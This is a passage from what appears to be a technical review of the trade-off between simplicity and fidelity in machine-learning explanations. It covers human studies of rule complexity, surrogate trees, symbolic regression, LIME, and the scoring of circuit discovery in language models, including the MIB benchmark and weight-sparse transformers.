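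Within one network, the figures look like a frontier because of how the gap is calculated. Its proxy is the plain gradient's expected frequency minus the method's own, so each method's gap and expected frequency must add up to the plain gradient's expected frequency. With ReLU units, that sum is 0.390 for both SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. Any method that smooths by a given amount loses exactly that amount of measured fidelity, so no smoothing method can dominate another. The proxy also ignores position, because moving a pattern across the image leaves its power spectrum unchanged. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it seems a serious drawback in a fidelity measure, since a heat map could highlight the wrong corner of the image and still have a gap of zero. The integral definition would catch that error.

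Switching to smoother units roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient map, with no gap. To compare the two networks fairly, the researchers stopped training at set accuracy levels. The result helps someone about to train a network, but not someone who has to explain an existing one, because the retrained network is a different model.

### What people find complex

All these measures stand in for human effort, and few researchers have checked how well. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the most direct test. The researchers wrote rule sets by hand about aliens' food preferences or the medicines that suited them, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or work out whether changing one fact would change the answer. The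 researchers recorded response time, accuracy and a difficulty rating from 1 to 5.

They ran three experiments in each of the two settings. The first varied size, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. The second varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether the rules gave each concept a name or spelled it out wherever it occurred. The third varied how many times the relevant terms appeared, from two to five. They recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed a practice test and did not stall on a question. The table gives the estimated effects on response time, for correct answers only.

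| Change to the rule set | Medicine setting (seconds) | Food setting (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more output term per line | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | +1.9 | +0.9 |

The concept effects were statistically significant in both settings, and the repetition effects were not significant in either. For the two size effects, the paper's text reports significance only in the food setting, but the p-values in its table indicate significance only in the medicine setting. Difficulty ratings mostly followed response times. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed.

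One new concept thus added about as much time as five or six extra lines. A line count would miss this, and a single complexity score for a rule list could reasonably count a definition more heavily than a rule. The exact ratio deserves little weight, though, because it compares separate groups of people. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the longer technical report on the same experiments, also reports that participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, whereas they may have been able to skip many of the extra lines.

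The effect of naming is harder to reconcile with the measures. Names shorten an explanation, as they did for parity, where they cut 111 operations to 27. But Lage and colleagues' participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named concepts. Each name was unfamiliar and appeared only twice, so learning it had little chance to save time. The researchers suggest testing whether the result holds for concepts that are familiar or recur more often.

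The task affected response time at least as much as the explanation's size did. In the size experiments, questions about a changed fact took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain prediction, while lengthening the explanation from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a smaller model also leads to better decisions. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave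 their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The model was simple enough to learn, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind those who saw none. From a size measure, one would expect people to do better with two visible weights than with eight, but not to do worse with eight than with none.

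The advantage didn't carry over to decisions. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, although they would have done better to follow either. When the model badly overpriced the last test case, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights corrected the error less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results. In a third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared. The harm also largely disappeared in a fourth experiment when the screen warned that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. The number of features seemed to make little difference to whether people caught the model's mistakes.

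Newer studies also find that a simpler explanation can feel easier without improving comprehension much. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) took equations that score loans and online transactions by multiplying features together and turned them into three kinds of simpler rule. Participants found all three easier than the equation. But they correctly identified how a given feature affected the prediction 92–100% of the time with every version, including the equation, which left little room for improvement. The simplifications also reduced predictive performance somewhat, and the two professions in the study preferred different ones. Finance and risk staff chose a directional rule in 57% of assessments and the point-based scores in 29%, while AI researchers chose the point-based scores in 72% and the directional rule in 18%.

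*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) varied the form of explanations instead of their size. Participants rated rules as the easiest to understand and the most satisfying, but no form significantly changed their confidence in their decisions.

Sometimes a larger explanation is better. Lage and colleagues cite work by Kulesza and colleagues, who found that people needed fairly complete explanations of a recommendation system to understand it accurately. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question the assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable and look at how plausible rules seem. A loan officer may well find "refuse if income is low and debts are high" more convincing than "refuse if income is low", even though every measure in this section counts the first as more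 complex.

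## Drawing the curve for rules, trees and formulas

Rules, trees and formulas are the easiest explanations to plot, because an analyst can fit them to almost any model without looking inside it. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an early version of the method. Their algorithm, TREPAN, asks a trained network for its answers on chosen inputs and grows a decision tree that approximates the network. To get a curve instead of a single tree, the analyst repeats the fitting at several sizes:

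1. Collect or generate a large set of inputs, and record the model's output on each.
2. Fit one surrogate at each of a series of sizes, such as trees of depth one to ten, using most of these inputs.
3. Measure each surrogate's fidelity on the remaining inputs.
4. Discard every surrogate that another one dominates, and plot the rest.

The analyst doesn't need the model's training data. Fossemò and colleagues, for example, explain a network that predicts people's taste in recipes. They query it on sampled inputs and report the running time along with the fidelity and length of the resulting logical theories. When fitting explanations, capping their size works better than penalizing it, since varying the penalty weight λ can skip points on the frontier.

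Surrogates have to be scored on held-out inputs because a large one can fit accidents of the sample used for fitting. The lowest possible error on that sample never rises with size, since a larger tree can always reproduce a smaller one, but error on held-out inputs may rise, and the oversized trees are then dominated by smaller trees with lower error. Held-out scores are still estimates. With 1,000 held-out loan applications, list D's 5% disagreement has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so E's one-point lead over D could be due to chance.

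Most tree-learning programs choose one question at a time and don't search for the best tree of a given size, so a better program might find a lower curve.

### Coverage as a third axis

A surrogate may need to imitate the model only in part of the input space. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy classifier with a winding boundary as an example. A tree of depth five with seven leaves matched the classifier on 92% of a grid of points. A straight line would do badly over the whole grid, but it can follow the boundary closely within a small enough region. Narrowing the region therefore tends to raise fidelity at a given complexity, or reduce the complexity needed to reach a given fidelity.

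The drawback is lower coverage. An accurate one-line account of a tiny region is of little use, so Poyiadzi and colleagues treat coverage as a third objective. Suppose a new four-rule list disagrees with the bank's network on 5% of applications for loans under 10,000 and doesn't cover larger loans. It matches D's fidelity with six fewer rules, but it doesn't dominate D, which covers every application. Adding an objective usually leaves more explanations on the frontier.

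Poyiadzi and colleagues drew a sphere around the input they wanted to explain, sampled 2,000 points inside it, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to a network's answers on those points. As they shrank the sphere, fidelity rose and then levelled off. The weight on one feature was positive for the largest sphere and negative for the smaller ones. Someone who saw only one radius could therefore misjudge the direction of that feature's effect, and the researchers recommend examining a range of radii.

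They also refitted the surrogate 500 times at each radius, on fresh samples of 200 points, to see how much the result depended on sampling. As the radius grew, fidelity generally fell and the fits varied slightly more. On a diabetes dataset, they also varied the number of non-zero weights, which gave one curve per radius. The curves tended to improve as the radius shrank.

This is usually true, but not always. In the earlier example, the network approves 95% of applications, so the empty rule list, which approves everybody, agrees with it 95% of the time. In a small region around a borderline applicant, the network may refuse half the applications, and the list's agreement there falls to 50%. Only the worst-case error is certain not to rise when the region shrinks, because the largest error in part of a region can't exceed the largest error in the whole.

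Radius is also a crude measure of coverage. Two spheres of the same size can contain very different shares of the actual applicants, and a sphere gives one unit of every feature equal weight. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest stretching the sphere into an ellipsoid that reflects the user's needs. In a companion paper, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021), they warn that popular local methods pursue different objectives and extract different information from the model, so their explanations are generally not comparable. A graph that includes several of these methods needs one definition of the region and one fidelity measure for all of them.

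### Searching for the whole frontier

Torfah and colleagues compute every frontier point for a given class of explanations and sample of inputs, instead of fitting surrogates size by size. Their explanations are decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The user sets the maximum number of nodes, lists the questions a diagram may contain, and gives higher weights to preferred questions. A diagram's explainability score is the sum of the weights of the questions it uses and a reward for each unused node. Its correctness score is the share of sampled inputs for which its output matches the model's.

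The program then turns the search into a weighted maximum satisfiability problem, which is a set of logical statements where some must hold and others earn points if they hold. Standard solvers can find the solution with the most points. The compulsory statements ensure that the diagram is well formed and record which sampled inputs it gets right. The optional ones award points for each correct input, preferred question and unused node. The diagram with the most points must be on the frontier, since any diagram that dominated it would have earned more.

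So far this is a weighted sum, which could miss unsupported points like list B. The program gets around this by dividing the search:

1. It finds one frontier diagram, using the whole range of explainability scores.
2. It rules out everything better on both scores, which cannot exist, and everything worse on both, which is dominated.
3. It runs the solver again on each of the two remaining ranges, one with higher explainability scores and one with lower.
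4. It keeps a new diagram only if no diagram already found dominates it, and then divides the range again.
5. It stops when no range contains another diagram.

On the loan example with λ = 1, this procedure first finds D. It then finds E among lists with more than ten rules and B among lists with fewer than ten, where B scores better than A and C. Finally, it finds A among lists with fewer than four rules and C among those with between four and ten, and discards C because B dominates it.

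Torfah and colleagues' main example is an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera and a neural network. They explain a separate module that determines when to trust the camera. One diagram on the frontier uses only the time of day, and has a correctness of 0.61 and an explainability of 0.95. Another also uses clouds and the aircraft's starting position, and scores 0.94 and 0.71. According to a third, which scores 0.90 and 0.89, the camera is reliable at any hour if the aircraft starts within half a metre of the centreline, but only between 8 a.m. and noon if it starts between 0.5 and 2.5 metres away.

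Most people would probably pick the third, but Torfah and colleagues leave that decision to the user, whose preferences the explainability score only approximates. They prove that for any way of combining the two scores that rewards improvement on each, the full list includes a diagram with the best possible result. By contrast, when they ran MinDS, a tool that minimises a weighted sum, with 15 values of λ, it produced no counterpart to some of their diagrams. The user can also guide the search by asking for something more accurate or more explainable after each diagram.

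They tested the method on three models, with diagrams of up to seven nodes:

| Model explained | Sampled inputs | Frontier diagrams | Median time per diagram (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover network | 338 | 4 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Theorem-prover network | 703 | 3 | 3.6 | 18.1 |
| Aircraft module | 333 | 7 | 5.7 | 388.5 |
| Aircraft module | 555 | 5 | 11.2 | 616.5 |
| Bank loan network | 365 | 7 | 9.0 | 387.6 |
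| Bank loan network | 608 | 4 | 18.0 | 1,299.2 |

Each model had fewer frontier diagrams with the larger sample, so the frontier depended partly on the sample. With 333 inputs, getting one more input right raises a diagram's correctness by 0.3 percentage points, which can be enough to put it on the frontier.

The smaller sample sizes come from a formula that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error within five percentage points of the best in the class. This version of the formula assumes that some diagram in the class matches the model perfectly, which is a strong assumption for diagrams with seven nodes. Without it, the aircraft module needs about 14,000 inputs instead of 333. The satisfiability problem grows in proportion to the sample, so a search that already took minutes for some diagrams could become much slower.

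### The best formula at each length

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of inputs and outputs. If the outputs come from a neural network, the formula is a surrogate for the network. The number of possible formulas to search grows exponentially with formula length.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that evolves formulas. PySR starts with many separate populations of short random formulas. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population, usually picks the fittest, changes part of a copy, and replaces the population's oldest member with the copy. From time to time, it simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants. It also keeps a separate list of the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity.

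Complexity here means the number of nodes when the formula is drawn as a tree, so 3.2 + x₁ has a complexity of three. Users can change how much each kind of node adds to the total. Cranmer argues that they should, because a function that is routine for a particle physicist may confuse someone who studies fluids.

PySR penalises formulas whose lengths are currently common in the population, which keeps the search active at every length. A fixed penalty on complexity would concentrate the search on one part of the curve. PySR's penalty affects only the search. The curve uses the most accurate formula found at each length, so it does not depend on a choice of λ.

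The best formula at one length may still be worse than a shorter one. As *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) explains, PySR therefore reports a formula only if it has a lower loss than every simpler one, which leaves some lengths missing from the final curve. The paper fits equations to an emulator, a fast substitute for astrophysical simulations, and lowers the maximum complexity from PySR's default of 30 to 20 because each equation has to describe the effect of only one input.

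*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a more systematic search. For small problems, the program tries formulas in order of increasing complexity and keeps each one that is more accurate than every formula before it. Most candidates fit so badly that the program can reject them after checking a few data points.

For larger problems, the program first trains a neural network on the data and examines how the network's output changes with its inputs. This can show that the unknown function splits into parts with fewer inputs each, such as a product of two simpler functions. The program builds a frontier for each part and combines them. If one part has 10 candidates and another has 12, there are 120 combinations, and the program removes the dominated ones before it adds the next part. According to Udrescu and colleagues, the number of frontier points typically grows only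 with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so removing dominated combinations saves much work.

The program found a frontier of four formulas for data on kinetic energy. One was the classical approximation mv²/2, and another was Einstein's more complicated formula, which remains accurate near the speed of light. A student and a particle physicist would reasonably choose different formulas.

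Like the curves from most tree learners, PySR's curve shows only the best models its search has found. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) avoids this by trying every equation up to a given complexity. This guarantees the true frontier for the chosen set of operations, provided the program also finds the best constants for each equation. The number of equations grows exponentially with complexity, so the method is limited to short ones.

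### Comparing explanations from the same class

An exact search is a useful check on other methods. If a method appears to beat the best possible explanation of a given size, it must be using explanations that the exact search did not allow. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found this with LIME, which explains one output at a time with a short weighted sum.

They trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten predictions from each, making 160 tasks. For each task, their exact solver searched for the explanation with the lowest average squared error on 5,000 nearby inputs, using at most five non-zero weights. The explanation also had to be anchored, meaning that it reproduced the network's output exactly on the input being explained. LIME received the same inputs and weight limit, but it does not enforce anchoring.

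LIME often had the lower error. On the COMPAS data, for instance, its error was 0.094 and the solver's was 0.104. But LIME broke the anchoring condition in all 160 tasks. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, it missed the network's output on the explained input by more than half the distance between the two classes. LIME's advantage was closely correlated with the size of this miss (r = 0.92) and mostly disappeared when the miss was small. In 56 tasks, LIME did worse than the solver despite having more freedom.

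The argument is strongest on the ten datasets with up to 69 features, where the solver proved its answers optimal. On the other six, it ran out of time in 58 of 60 tasks, so part of LIME's lead there could be due to the unfinished search. A faster approximate method that Koriche and colleagues developed reached almost the same errors as the solver on all 16 datasets, which makes it less likely that the solver's answers were far from optimal.

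LIME's designers never promised anchoring, and a user who wants a good average fit nearby might not need it. But Koriche and colleagues also measured relevance error, the average squared difference between the network's output on the explained input and its outputs on inputs to which the explanation gives the same value. LIME did worse than the solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with a median error 1.3 times as high. The researchers' framework is designed to reduce this error, so the measure somewhat favours their methods.

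They then drew curves for four datasets by varying the limit from one to eight weights. The relevance error of both anchored methods fell steadily as the limit rose. LIME's was higher at every size, and on COMPAS it did not fall steadily. With eight weights it was roughly four times the solver's. A plot of average error alone would have made LIME look like the better method on COMPAS at five weights.

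### What theory says about the curve's shape

As with trees, the best achievable error for any kind of explanation never rises as the size limit increases. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states this for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, and also identifies where the curve reaches zero. If an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation's program would also compute the model, and the model's shortest program could not be longer.

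This limit is weak, since a single disagreement among billions of inputs satisfies it. It also allows a short, perfect explanation of a network that is larger than its function requires. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so an analyst can't use the theorem to find where a particular curve ends.

Rao also gives an upper limit on the complexity needed to describe models whose output changes at a bounded rate. The limit comes from dividing the range of each input into equal slices and describing the model by one constant in each resulting cell. Halving the width of the slices halves the guaranteed error, but with ten inputs it multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Many models need far less complexity; for example, eleven numbers exactly describe a weighted sum of ten inputs.

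Not every curve shows diminishing returns throughout, with each extra unit of complexity reducing the error by less than the one before. Rao proves that this pattern holds beyond some level of complexity and takes this as support for choosing the simplest acceptable explanation. But the theorem is satisfied trivially once the error reaches zero, because more complexity can't reduce it further, so it doesn't describe the part of the curve where people have to choose between simplicity and accuracy.

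An error curve can stay flat for many tree sizes and then drop suddenly. This happens when a tree has to predict parity, meaning whether the number of true inputs is odd or even. If all combinations of ten true–false inputs are equally likely, a tree of depth nine or less is wrong exactly half the time, because each leaf omits at least one input and so covers as many odd cases as even ones. A tree of depth ten can test all ten inputs and make no errors. The curve stays at 50% error through depth nine and drops to zero at ten, so an analyst who stopped at depth six would wrongly conclude that larger trees don't help.

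In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask how deep a tree must be when nobody knows in advance how often each input will occur. For yes-or-no models and trees built from a fixed class of simple questions, they prove that exactly one of three cases applies. They illustrate each case with a model that answers "yes" inside a disc and "no" outside it.

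In the first case, trees cannot approximate the model arbitrarily well. Suppose each question can only test whether a point lies to the left or right of some vertical line. No such tree can distinguish the centre of the disc from a point directly above it. If those two points each occur half the time, every such tree has an error of 50%, whatever its depth.

In the second case, where the questions may use lines at any angle, trees can reach any accuracy, but no single depth limit works for every mix of inputs. A tree can enclose the disc in a polygon, and more sides give a closer fit. But the more closely the inputs crowd around the edge of the disc, the more sides the polygon needs to keep the same accuracy, and there is no limit to how closely they can crowd.

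In the third case, a single maximum depth is enough for every mix of inputs and every level of accuracy. Suppose no inputs fall in a narrow ring just outside the disc. A polygon whose edge runs through the ring then separates the inputs inside the disc from those outside. If the ring's width is a tenth of the disc's radius, an octagon fits, and a tree can check its eight sides with eight questions. If the width is a hundredth of the radius, 23 sides are enough.

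Bressan and colleagues prove that if a limit on the number of questions holds for every mix of inputs, even one that grows as the permitted error shrinks, then a constant limit does too. This rules out models that need, say, one more question each time the permitted error halves. The proof starts from trees of a fixed depth that beat a coin toss by a fixed margin on every mix. For any finite sample, a majority vote among a fixed number of these trees can be right on every input. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, and so on, turns the vote into one tree whose depth does not depend on the desired accuracy. A large enough sample extends the result to the full mix of inputs.

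The constant limit requires the class of questions to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a class can produce. For richer classes, the proof shows only that the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of one over the error. The three cases also hold for other measures of complexity, including the size of a logical circuit.

The theorem establishes which trees exist but gives no practical method for finding them. A tree of the constant depth may also be far too large for a person to read. Strictly speaking, the second case cannot arise on a computer, because the set of possible inputs is finite, and some maximum depth is then always enough if trees can approximate the model at all. For such models, what matters in practice is how large that maximum is. For ten-input parity, it is ten when the tree tests one input at a time.

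## Drawing the curve for circuits inside a network

A rule list or a formula is a separate model that imitates a network, whereas a circuit is a subset of the network's own components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. A circuit's complexity is usually the number of connections it contains, and its fidelity is how much of the network's behaviour remains without the rest of the network.

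The most studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The edges are the connections along which one node reads another's output. The curve then takes four steps:

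1. Score each connection by its effect on the answer.
2. Keep the k connections with the highest scores.
3. Run the model on the prompt, but ablate every other connection, often by giving it the value it takes on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with other names.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives, and repeat with other values of k.

The most direct way to score a connection is to ablate it alone and rerun the model, which is slow when there are thousands of connections. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with ACDC, which repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest measured effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effects from gradients, and its variant EAP-IG improves the estimates by averaging gradients along a path between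 two inputs. Edge Pruning instead trains an on–off mask over the connections.

### A score that can exceed 1

Circuits usually get a normalised score:

score = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of performance averaged over prompts. It is usually the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one. The empty circuit has every connection ablated. The formula has the same form as loss recovered, with the logit difference in place of the loss.

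Suppose a tiny network has three connections whose effects on the logit difference are additive. The logit difference is 3 when the network is intact and −1 when all three connections are ablated. Connection A adds 3, B adds 2, and C subtracts 1.

| Connections kept | Logit difference | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −0.25 |
| A | 2 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 4 | 1.25 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 |

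The circuit with A and B scores 1.25 because it leaves out C, the connection that works against the right answer. Adding C lowers the score to 1 but improves fidelity, since the circuit now behaves exactly like the network. If fidelity means closeness to 1, A alone dominates A and B together, because both circuits are 0.25 away from 1 and A is smaller.

GPT-2-small has components like C. Some of its attention heads lower the scores of the names they read, and a circuit without them can do the task better than the model does. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored four IOI circuits with three kinds of replacement value:

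| Circuit | Size | Average values | Values from another prompt | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |

Edge Pruning's circuits are the furthest from 1 when the ablation uses average values and the closest when it uses values from another prompt. A curve for circuits therefore means little unless its caption specifies the ablation.

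Scores can also fall below zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. The circuit found on sentences with three people scored −0.85 on sentences of the same kind, so it favoured the right answer less than the empty circuit did. *MechRL* (2026) avoids scores above 1 by using the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. Its score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for the empty circuit, and a circuit gets no extra credit for doing the task better than the model.

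### The benchmark's two areas

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and the results of a contest based on it. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2-small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion. The benchmark pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right. Each method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections.

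MIB reduces each curve to two numbers. If f(k) is the normalised score of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A curve that stays at 1.3 has a CPR of 1.3 and a CMD of 0.3, while one that stays at 0.9 has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. Since higher is better for CPR and lower is better for CMD, the two scores rank these curves in opposite orders. A circuit can raise its CPR by doing the task better than the model, but its CMD is best when it does the task as well as the model does. CMD is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to explain the model.

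*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding connections that work against the right answer. These connections have large effects, so they enter the circuit early and lower the curve. The objection is fair for small circuits, but a circuit that never includes such connections misrepresents the model.

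Among the earlier methods listed by Arad and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG had the highest CPR in eight of the eleven model-task pairs. Three teams then entered eight new methods in the contest. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the connection scores from four methods and achieved the strongest CPR. Nikankin and colleagues, who did especially well on CMD, resampled the training prompts, dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples, and controlled the mix of helpful and harmful connections. The table shows the IOI results for two models.

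| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Mondorf and colleagues | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |

A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.7 on these tasks, so all four methods do much better than chance.

The two scores in a row cannot describe the same circuits. A curve with an average height of 2.43 is on average at least 1.43 away from 1, so its CMD cannot be 0.03. An analyst can, however, build two families of circuits from the same connection scores. Ranking by signed score puts the helpful connections first and raises CPR, while ranking by absolute size also includes harmful ones and keeps the curve near 1. A method that leads on both scores may therefore have no single circuit that is good on both.

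Both areas also give very little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person has some chance of reading. Sizes up to 5% of the connections make up a twentieth of the horizontal axis. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compare two curves from a subject–verb agreement task. One rises from the smallest circuits onwards, and the other stays at zero until about 1% of the components and then overshoots. The late curve scores better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and narrowly better on CMD (0.05 against 0.06). They propose averaging over the logarithm of circuit size and capping the score at 1, which puts the early curve ahead, 0.76 to 0.59. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a target score, such as 85%, and uses the area only to describe partial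 recovery.

Newer methods keep improving on the original results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested a gradient method called RelP on Llama-3.1 and got the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) on twelve model-task pairs. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the model. JuntaLearner's average CMD was about 0.24, against 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution.

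None of these scores compares a circuit with the true one, because there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real language models, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes. MIB partly makes up for this with artificial models whose circuits are known by construction.

### Backup heads and missing errors

Scoring connections or heads one at a time can put the wrong ones first. In GPT-2-small, a few main heads copy the right name to the output. If only these are ablated, backup heads take over and the output changes little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, so a ranking by individual effects would put the backups first. When they held downstream components at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

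JuntaLearner uses this idea and also scores sets of heads together. It looks for heads whose removal destroys performance on the task, whereas Matryoshka attribution looks for heads that can do the task alone. The two searches can return different circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much removing a circuit harms performance on its own task and on others. In their tests, some methods found circuits whose removal harmed other tasks more than the intended one.

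A circuit with a high normalised score can also fail to reproduce the model's errors. GPT-2-small made only 225 errors in one set of 26,000 IOI prompts, so errors hardly affect an average. With average replacement values, Zhang and colleagues' four circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts that it got right but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit scored 0.956, so it would look nearly complete on a curve of normalised scores, but it reproduced only about 15% of the errors. In a separate test, adding 63 nodes to that circuit, each an attention head at one position in the sentence, raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

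The rarity of errors explains only part of the gap between how well circuits preserve right and wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues searched for circuits in Gemma-2 using the hard science questions, the model got 38% of the examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections still kept 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors also tend to be close calls, so a small disturbance can reverse them. Comparing right and wrong answers that were equally close narrowed several of the gaps but left others, including all of those on IOI.

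### Training a network to have small circuits

If an ordinary network's circuits are too large to read, one option is to train a different network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

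They then found circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained an on–off mask with a penalty on size, then adjusted the size until the loss just met a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right token. They set everything outside the circuit to its average activation. Here a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single non-zero weight, so the sizes are not comparable with MIB's, where one edge may join two whole attention heads.

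Gao and colleagues drew two curves. The first plots circuit size against task loss within one model. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model with a similar loss on its training data. The second plots circuit size against loss on the training data, with one point per model. Zeroing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model improved the whole frontier, and widening it with the number of non-zero weights held fixed reduced both circuit size and loss, partly because each neuron then had fewer connections. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

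The second curve does not measure fidelity. As with the image networks retrained with smoother units, each point is a different model, not just a different explanation. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense models of similar ability. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls training a new model a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits.

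To explain an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it, with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

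Some of the sparse circuits are small enough to draw in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. A circuit for counting nested brackets averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a low loss on the prompts used to find it.

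A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

### Small circuits the model does not use

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on three English-language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense model, although on one task only two sparse models did. But several tests suggested that the search could assemble circuits that the model does not use.

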